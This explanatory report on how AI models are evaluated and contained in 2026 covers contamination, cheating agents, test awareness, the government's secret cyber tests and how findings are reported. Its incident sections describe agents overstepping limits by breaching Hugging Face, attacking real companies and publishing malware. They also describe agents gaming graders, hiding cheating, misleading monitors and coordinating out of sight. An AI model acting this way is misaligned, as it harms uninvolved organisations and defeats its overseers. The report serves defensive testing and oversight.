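The last objection is about motive, because CAISI is instructed to ensure American dominance of international standards, which is odd for a neutral examiner. Its findings have not always favored American firms, though. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost as well as performance. The 2026 evaluation found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs across the seven ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Z.ai also did better on security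 than other Chinese developers. This doesn't prove that CAISI is impartial, but a propaganda exercise would probably have left out the findings that favored Chinese developers.

### The American cyber tests of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had completed the testing framework that the June executive order called for. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tests measure the offensive hacking ability of advanced models before release. The announcement came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' systems.

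The White House would not disclose which metrics the tests use or when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official also declined to tell reporters how the government would report results (Herald Business, *White House finalizes AI security testing framework*). Politico's sources said that the tests would cover only the top models from American developers and leave out cheaper ones. If so, the framework would not apply to GLM-5.2.

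Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

A columnist in Semafor's *View* conceded that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, but thought that critics had misread the situation and that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". In this view, the tests exist mainly to give the government an early look at what models can do, and any government would keep early knowledge of new ways to attack computers secret.

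Testers can reasonably keep their results and questions secret, but the same reasons don't apply to their methods. UK AISI keeps its hacking tasks private but still publishes its token budgets, the number of attempts, its costs and the shape of its curves. The American government could do the same without helping an attacker. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that stayed below the classified threshold lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

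### What models can do now

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best evidence, and it is changing fastest. Irregular reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that models once consistently failed the challenges its experts designed. By March 2026, their success rate on the hardest tier had risen from almost zero to about 60%. In 2023, models in UK AISI's tests could do the work of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that require ten or more years of experience.

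UK AISI measures progress with a time horizon, its estimate of how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models in mid-2026, the horizon on narrow hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. With the smaller budget, the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. This estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when UK AISI left out any one model. For models from the past year, the larger budget makes the trend about 60% steeper. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of individual tasks.

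The evidence on biology and chemistry is more limited. Models beat specialists on written questions and on planning and troubleshooting experiments, but these tests don't show how much a model would help a novice in the lab, which is what uplift studies are designed to measure.

Developers have released stronger models since these evaluations, so all the figures are probably too low for December 2026. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, and CAISI's two assessments fall in the same range. If that holds, models that anyone can download should be able to finish "The Last Ones" by about January 2027, and no developer will be able to restore safeguards that users have removed from them.

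## Keeping the test valid and contained

A model that can take over a practice network can also interfere with its own test. It may already know the answers, find them while it works, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2026, several models under test broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

### Questions that leak into training data

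Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which often includes published test questions. A model that would answer 60% of fresh questions correctly will score about 72% (30% + 0.7 × 60%) if 30% of the test has leaked and the model has memorised those answers. Testers can't detect the leak from the score alone, so they reword the questions, or write new ones after the model's training has ended, and see whether the score drops.

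The customs testers kept their shipments away from the vendor, but the agency announces its big seizures to the press, so the language model inside the agent may have learned about them from news reports. Suppose 100 of the 400 test shipments came from publicised seizures, and the agent found 98 of those and 274 of the other 300. It scored 91% on the 300, with a 95% interval from about 88% to 94%, so the 90% claim is unproven again. The agent may have done better on the publicised shipments because the model had learned from the reports, or because those smugglers were clumsier. The testers cannot tell which from these figures, so they have to replace the 100 shipments with cases that never reached the news.

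NIST tries to prevent leaks by keeping test data out of developers' reach. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected fields on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). NIST calls the programme a "sequestered testbed environment".

Held-back test data become less useful each time they are used. Sending questions to a model through the developer's online service gives the developer a copy, which it has to promise to delete. Repeated scoring also reveals information, but more slowly. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 90%, and their scores on a 100-question test differ only by chance, the best will typically score about 95%, and the developer can advertise that score. Testers can limit the number of submissions or keep a final set of questions that nobody has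 used.

### Agents that cheat

An agent with tools can look for the answers during the test. CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests for cheating and found two kinds, which NIST's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* calls solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. The customs agent, for example, might find the testers' answer sheet in a shared folder. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the job. If the program reads its list of prohibited shipments from a file the agent can edit, the agent could cut the list down to the shipments it found. NIST notes that METR had already seen models raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code.

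CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it gave an AI reviewer a rubric for each benchmark. The rubric listed the known ways to cheat, with examples of what did and did not count, and an "other" category for anything new. According to NIST, the reviewer could also flag a solution as unintended. Staff then checked every reported case of successful cheating. This removes false alarms but does not find cheating the reviewer missed. Testers can estimate how much was missed by reading a random sample of the logs the reviewer passed. If they read 300 and find no cheating, the rate among the passed logs is probably below 1%.

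Testers can't rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it afterwards, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

Cheating can also be hard to define. In its training records, OpenAI found an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it read the original, copied the code and was rewarded, which made such behaviour more likely in future. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no time setting, so the agent took control of the computer and changed its clock. OpenAI points out that people often want agents to find shortcuts. CAISI therefore advises evaluators to close loopholes, write clear rules into the prompt, and agree for each benchmark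 what agents may do, which also makes different evaluators' scores comparable (NIST).

Testers then have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 20. Its score is 80% if the cheats count as successes and 60% if they count as failures. Dropping them gives 75%, which is probably too high because agents tend to cheat on the tasks they find hardest. It is better to close the loophole, rerun the 20 tasks and report how many times the agent cheated.

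### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may notice that a scenario is artificial, and this can distort the results. The test will be too reassuring if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being watched, and too alarming if the model does harm because it believes nothing is real, unless that belief is wrong and the harm is real.

Testers can measure how a model's behavior depends on how real the setting looks. They restart a recorded run from a chosen point, edit what the model sees so that the setting looks more or less real, and compare its actions. Anthropic did this in 2026 and also questioned its models afterwards. One model was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. In a simulated exercise, two newer models did serious harm about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the setting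 was a simulation, so the result does not settle what they would do on a real network.

The customs agency already has a partial check because it slips made-up shipments into the agent's daily work. If the agent finds a much smaller share of these than of similar shipments in the formal test, it may be treating the test differently from its daily work.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It used its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents could still install software packages from Artifactory, a repository that OpenAI hosted inside its research network.

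Agents had been misusing this store for two months. On 12 May one of them needed a missing file during training and left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and began using the store as a message board. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in the store and obtained an administrator's credentials. A monitor raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced it to the test, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. The store failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

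Early on 8 July the agents were back on the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks. They found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers expose their own passwords. Agents working on separate tasks shared these through a new message board. Within 13 hours of first running code on one server, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

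By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and taken some private data. They had also staged the attack through a customer's account at another company and an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

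Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its test until 20 July, after an alarm about agents inside its own network.

OpenAI blames impossible tasks, models it had trained to be persistent, and the messages between agents. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent that has run out of honest ways to solve a task is in much the same position either way. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work, so giving models enough time to perform at their best made a break-out more likely.

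OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut attacks on infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Both results come from OpenAI's own experiments after the event, and catching an incident that the designers have already studied is an easy test for a monitor.

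### Anthropic's review and the outside firm

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges in environments that Irregular had built and run. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

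- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack an invented company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the invented company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Over about an hour, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used.
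- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found the three cases on 24 July and notified those affected on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. The first search missed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found this case in August while preparing logs for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

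Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that they were not in a simulation, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made the setting look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The revision counts in Anthropic's favour, and it shows the risk of accepting a model's own account of what it believed.

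Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the search missed a case. UK AISI saw agents misbehave far more often in a test where all of them had open internet access.

### The British institute's own incident

UK AISI ran the test itself and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools while attacking a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

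In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and shut down every run within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm.

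Errors in the prompt made some tasks look impossible, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. According to Pinsent Masons, the institute had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and says it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

Meta has also disclosed that its models reached beyond their test environment during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An executive at the security firm Mitiga counted about 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that about half reached an outside party, in one case the Australian government's Medicare portal.

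### American guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The table matches some of the practices, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), with the summer's incidents.

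| Stage | Selected practices | Where they would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Allow only listed network destinations, through a monitored gateway; start a run only when leaders accept the risk | UK AISI left the whole internet open |
| Detect | Watch the model, its software, the machine and the network; plant "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent out of bounds | Anthropic found its cases by searching old logs |
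| Respond | Shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents | OpenAI let the June run continue |
| Recover | Rebuild from clean copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident | OpenAI restarted on 7 July, and agents were online the next day |
| Report | Tell everyone whose systems an agent broke into, including those it used on the way to another target | The agents used other companies' customers to reach Hugging Face |

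The advice on recovery is necessary but would not have been enough in July. Replaying the June attack against OpenAI's rebuilt store would have shown that the repair worked, but the agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI needed somebody to look for new flaws before the restart. The agencies recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before the controls go into use. They add that testers should use AI for this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

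The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a smuggler's email makes the customs agent delete inspection requests, the agencies do not treat this as a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent to do it. NIST plans to cover more types of AI incident by updating its general incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

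Mitiga's executive objects that the agencies wrote their practices for laboratories and gave little help to the organisations that agents attack. The practices call for laboratories to notify victims and share timelines with them, but a victim needs its own records while it waits to be notified. The article recommends that organisations keep logs where an agent cannot change them and verify the agent's account of its actions.

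### What to require of a contractor

Suppose the customs agency's security firm wants to run an AI attacker with its safeguards off against a copy of the agent and the port's inspection system. The agency should refuse until the firm has satisfied it on five points.

An official should first check that the sandbox is isolated by watching the firm's staff try, from inside it, to reach an outside website, the live port network and every shared service. A written description is not enough, since Anthropic and Irregular both mistakenly believed that theirs was sealed. The staff should repeat these attempts before each set of runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks outside testers to allow only a connection to the model itself, and to have the model first try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. The firm should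 also show that each task has a solution and that no invented company shares its name with a real one. If a test needs the internet, the firm should list the permitted sites and block the rest.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the machine and leaves it online, the order still holds, but the statement of fact is false and may lead the model to believe that a real website is part of the exercise.

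The firm needs logs of the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, with reliable timestamps, stored where the agent cannot reach them. Some of OpenAI's models tried to erase or alter their records to fool the automatic graders, but this did not affect the logs that the graders and monitors saw. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning is useful but shouldn't be the only one. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its old incidents, Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitors into treating the real internet as a simulation. A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever traffic leaves the sandbox would not depend on the model's explanation. The agency can test the alarms by staging a harmless breach without warning the staff on duty.

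A test run must stop by default when a serious alarm goes off. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alarm is false. This rule would probably have ended the June run, but 30 minutes is still a long time when an agent can publish malware that 15 systems install within an hour. The monitor should therefore block the action and end the run automatically, then call a person. The run should also stop if the monitor fails. The agency and the firm should each name someone who can order a stop at any hour, and should rehearse a stop once.

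The contract should state who checks the internet connection, because Anthropic and Irregular each had some reason to think this was being handled. It should also state who compensates victims and pays for the investigation if an agent gets out. A small firm can't pay more than its assets allow, so the agency should ask for insurance that expressly covers damage by an AI agent under test. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 also saw a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

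Firms need a deadline for notifying victims, such as 24 hours after they have good reason to think an agent entered someone else's system. They should tell victims which credentials to change and give them the relevant logs, even if the investigation is unfinished. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

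A deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped the police, because nobody had discovered the tip. The contract should therefore also require the firm to search its logs for outside contact within a day or two of every run and certify to the agency that it has.

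## Reporting the results

A customs director has to act on the security firm's work without having watched any of it, with little to go on besides the firm's report. The same is true of a port manager who arrives next year and an auditor who asks three years from now why the agency bought the agent.

### What a usable report contains

The testers should begin by stating the decision that their results are meant to inform. For the invented customs agent, the decision is whether to put it into service at the larger port. If they leave this out, somebody will eventually use the results to justify something the testers never examined, such as putting the agent to work on air freight.

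The report should identify the version tested, including its settings and filters, and should date any comparison with other models. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Because the claim is limited to that time, it remains accurate even if better models have appeared since.

Readers also need to know which level of access the testers had. The statement "We found no sign that the agent had seen the test shipments before" is almost worthless if the testers saw only the agent's answers.

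Testers should state in their description of methods whether they checked every step or only the outcome. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, explained in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a test can miss a huge mistake along the way if it checks only whether an agent booked the right flight.

Reports should give results as counts, with a confidence interval beside each percentage. A reader who sees only 91% can't tell that it came from 274 of 300 shipments.

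The report should also include failures, including failures of the test itself. If the agent had crashed on 12 of those 300 shipments and the testers had dropped them without reporting it, its 274 successes would have been 95% of 288, comfortably above its 90% target. At a real port, a shipment would leave unopened if the agent crashed while checking it, so each crash should count as a miss.

The list of limits should include things that nobody tested. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. In August 2026 Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had reportedly dropped this subject from its latest public evaluations. Outsiders cannot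 tell whether the centre stopped running these tests or only stopped publishing the results, which a line headed "not tested" would have made clear.

Finally, the testers should state who paid them and who else does.

### A summary for the customs agent

Few directors will read past the first page, so the summary has to cover all of this briefly. The example below, for the customs agent, uses only illustrative figures and contains one weak sentence.

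> The customs agency must decide whether to use the agent for sea freight at its larger port. The security firm tested version 4.1 in October, with the email filter on. The firm could read the agent's instructions and logs, but not the weights or training data of the language model inside it. The agency paid for the tests, and the firm also works for the company that makes the language model. The agent flagged 274 of 300 prohibited shipments, or 91% (95% interval: 88% to 94%). The interval extends below 90%, so the firm can neither confirm nor rule out the claim that the agent finds at least 90%. Half of the 26 missed shipments had blurred scans. The firm left out another 100 shipments because news reports had described them. The agent wrongly flagged 75 of 5,000 lawful shipments, or 1.5% (1.2% to 1.9%), which is within the 2% limit. The firm estimates from a trial with 40 officers that officers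 who see the flags will open about 79% of prohibited shipments, compared with 59% for officers working alone. The agent blocked 99% of the 4,000 messages the firm sent to try to hijack it. The firm did not test the smaller port or air freight, and these results apply only to version 4.1.

The weak sentence is the one about hijacking. It is true, since 36 of the 4,000 messages worked, but a director will probably conclude that about one smuggler in 100 gets through. A smuggler can send as many messages as he likes about one container. The firm sent 100 messages about each of 40 shipments, and the 36 successes were spread over nine of them. The repaired sentence reads:

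> Attackers who could send up to 100 messages about each shipment made the agent ignore 9 of 40 shipments (95% confidence interval: 12% to 38%). One of the nine attacks succeeded on the first message. The attackers used three techniques, and the vendor has not yet fixed the agent's vulnerability to any of them.

The new version describes what an attacker achieved, which is what worries the directors. It is also longer and more awkward, so the vendor's press office will be tempted to go back to the old one.

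### Who gets to read the findings

The customs report goes to the agency that paid for it. Findings about general-purpose models reach people through five main channels, which differ mostly in how much an outsider can check.

| Channel | Who sees the findings | What an outsider can check | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public government assessment | Anyone | Version, methods and scores, and some of the tests by repeating them | Private test questions |
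| Classified findings | Officials with clearance | At most, that a test took place | Nearly everything |
| Private disclosure to the developer | The tester and the developer | Whatever either of them later publishes | Flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Developer's own summary | Anyone | Whether later outside tests agree with it | Results the developer preferred to leave out |
| A firm's public scoreboard | Anyone | How models compare on the same tests | The tests themselves |

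Public assessments are easiest to check when the model is open-weight, because anyone with enough computing power can run it. Britain's AISI published its hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026 and said it would test Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, the same way once its weights were released. Announcing a test in advance makes it harder for an institute to withhold an unfavorable result.

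Private disclosure gets flaws fixed quickly, but the public has to rely on the company that had the flaw for information about it. In May 2026, Rozen and Godoy of Reuters compiled what was known about the US government's tests of unreleased models. Every government finding they listed came from statements by Anthropic and OpenAI.

Developers also summarise outside tests in a system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks when it is released. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a candid system card can hurt the company that writes it, because it reveals the product's weaknesses to regulators, competitors and anyone who wants to sue. A rival that says little avoids this risk. Readers cannot verify either company's account, so they discount both. The paper proposes independent certification based on how systems perform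 in the real world. That would reward honest companies, but it depends on accredited certifiers, and hardly any exist yet.

Public scoreboards make it easy to compare many models. Gray Swan launched one, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. Scale AI supplied another in October with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it built with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported the company's results for about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. Models often answered questions that they had themselves marked as potentially dangerous.

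Scale keeps the questions private, so readers have to trust the company's questions and marking. Like Gray Swan, it does business with AI developers.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some findings should stay private, at least for a while. The text of a working attack helps other attackers until the vendor has fixed the flaw. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data. Companies share unreleased models and customer lists with testers on the understanding that rivals will not see them, and they would share less if testers broke that promise. The NSA also has good reason to keep its benchmark from hostile states.

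These arguments support withholding particular pages, but rarely a whole report. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on building browser attacks, for example, and nobody can learn how to attack a browser from that number. Even critics of the White House's secrecy accept this distinction. In a September 2026 letter to the president, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged him to release his framework for testing advanced models but acknowledged that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

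Blanket secrecy harms several groups. Other testers who find a danger cannot tell whether the government already tests for it or whether they need to. A company that the government leaves off its list of trusted partners cannot find out why. Buyers miss warnings about products they are considering. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators also argued that foreign customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process in Washington could suddenly cut off American ones. Their letter asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, a format that would also suit test reports.

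Car safety testing is an example of an open system. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and uses them to set standards, as the Associated Press noted. The comparison with AI testing is not exact, because attackers could use published AI test results to find weaknesses, which isn't a concern with crash data.

AI companies have sometimes been more open than the government. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published an analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Both came out within about six weeks of the public learning of the attack. The government itself recommends such openness. According to The Vanguard USA, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices in October, the last of which is for laboratories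 to share details of incidents with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

### CAISI's halt in publishing

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments, but the centre kept testing models and briefing other agencies. OpenAI was among the companies that defended the centre to officials, according to the Hindustan Times. Companies that provide models to CAISI for testing benefit when buyers can see that a competent organisation has tested them.

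On 26 June Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted the security reasons for involving the NSA, but pointed out that CAISI's public work on the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models had helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe products, which a classified finding could not have done.

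The halt was not complete. CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and later that month CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both assessments concern Chinese models. The order may have made an exception for foreign developers, or officials may have enforced it loosely, but the government has not published it.

In his August letter, Khanna asked Commerce to explain by 1 September why it had blocked the reports and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that Commerce had not formally replied to any of her own oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covered the whole department and did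 not single out CAISI.

By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISSI had "stopped publishing its research". This was broadly right about assessments of particular models, but the centre still publishes guidance. It helped to write the October practices on incidents, and on 24 November NIST released its draft on uplift studies for comment. Laboratories can therefore learn from CAISSI how to run a test, but a hospital choosing between two American models cannot find out how either performed.

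### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

In August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records of the White House framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It requested the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part, the terms they had agreed to and the legal basis for the programme. After receiving no records, it sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a fast response, because each new model would otherwise go through the review before anyone outside could see the rules.

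Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the procedure around the classified benchmark and the threshold that makes a model "covered", but not the benchmark or threshold themselves. It relies on the White House's account in August, when an official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but reportedly added that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The complaint also alleges that selected AI companies have already seen the terms.

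After the release of 132 heavily blacked-out pages in September, the two sides agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October the national cyber director's office replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to hand over key documents despite the September agreement.

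The government did have to supply an index that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises its contents:

| Record | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity law; internal deliberation or legal advice |
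| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The index is the most informative thing the lawsuit has produced. It shows that the framework is seven pages long. The messages begin five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were approving individual customers for early access before they had finished writing the rules.

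The government has a fair case for withholding the names of trusted partners, because companies gave it their customer lists in confidence. It also has a fair case for withholding the draft order, which is an ordinary internal document. Withholding the framework is much harder to defend. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, yet an official described the framework as unclassified in August, so either somebody classified it afterwards or the official was mistaken. The claim about internal deliberation also fits badly with a finished document, especially if companies have seen it. The government maintains that none of the seven pages contains a passage it could separate out and release.

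As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for refusing, and a judge could still reject some of them. The index also lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House launched in July, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

### From report to headline

Findings also change as the press reports them, often without anyone lying. The July assessment of Kimi K3 led to two headlines that seem to contradict each other. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* emphasised that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 managed a full browser exploit, while leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* emphasised that the model took over "The Last Ones", the 32-step practice network.

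Both headlines are accurate. Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 2% to 40%. The evaluators had given it initial access to the network, which was deliberately vulnerable. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses "when directed to do so and given initial network access". TechInformed included these conditions in its first paragraph, but people who saw only the headline missed them. Someone who runs a small company's network needs to know about the one success, and an official comparing China with the United States needs to know about the gap on browser attacks.

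Labels, like headlines, can distort results. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted to study how much uplift a model could give a novice in chemistry. But DualChem involved no novices and measures only how well models answer questions. A minister who read that a model "provides 67% uplift" would have been badly misinformed.

Companies have a stronger motive to describe test results misleadingly. Evolv Technologies, an American company that sells AI weapons scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums, had claimed that a British government security body, the National Protective Security Authority, tested its scanner. The authority does not do that kind of testing. A private company had run the tests using the authority's specification, and Evolv changed the wording in early 2024. The original claim implied a government endorsement, which would be far more persuasive to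 a school board than a private test that followed a government method.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, accused Evolv of deceiving customers about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. The settlement barred the company from making such unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts. The case was about what the scanners could do, but a buyer who had asked for the British test report, instead of relying on the sentence about it, could have spotted the problem with the endorsement much sooner.

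The customs agency can prevent most of this by requiring in its contract that the vendor mention the tests only in sentences the security firm has approved, and link to the full summary each time. The firm should also publish its own one-sentence version on the day the results come out, because journalists and salespeople will shorten the findings anyway. For the customs agent, it might write, "In October's tests, the agent kept false alarms within the limit but was not shown to find 90% of contraband, and testers tricked it into ignoring 9 of 40 shipments."

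## Acting on the results

Before deciding anything, the directors of the invented customs agency settle the claim that the October tests left open. They pay for one more test, on 720 prohibited shipments that were never in the news, and agree in advance to judge it on its own. The agent flags 670 of them, or 93%, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 95% (all the customs figures are illustrative). It finds enough contraband at the larger port, but it still has the weaknesses that let the security firm's attackers make it ignore 9 of 40 shipments.

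A mixed result like this can lead to five decisions, which an agency can combine.

| Decision | What it means for the customs agent | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and retest | The vendor repairs the weaknesses and the firm attacks again | The agency, if its contract obliges the vendor to do the work |
| Use with limits | The agent stops reading email, or may request inspections but never cancel them | The agency |
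| Refuse to buy | The officers go on working without it | The agency |
| Delay release | The start date slips; for a general-purpose model, the launch does | The agency for its own agent, the developer for a model |
| Withdraw | Somebody switches off an agent already in use | The agency, the vendor, the maker of the language model inside it or, since June 2026, the US Commerce Department |

### Who can say no

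Testers seldom hold any of these powers. On the civilian side of the US government, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal purchasing, runs a platform called USAi. According to GSA, employees can use it to try AI models before their agency decides what to buy. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help, and NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. CAISI also advises on choosing benchmarks and on hands-on tests in real federal work, and the two bodies are writing checklists that other agencies can adapt to their own missions.

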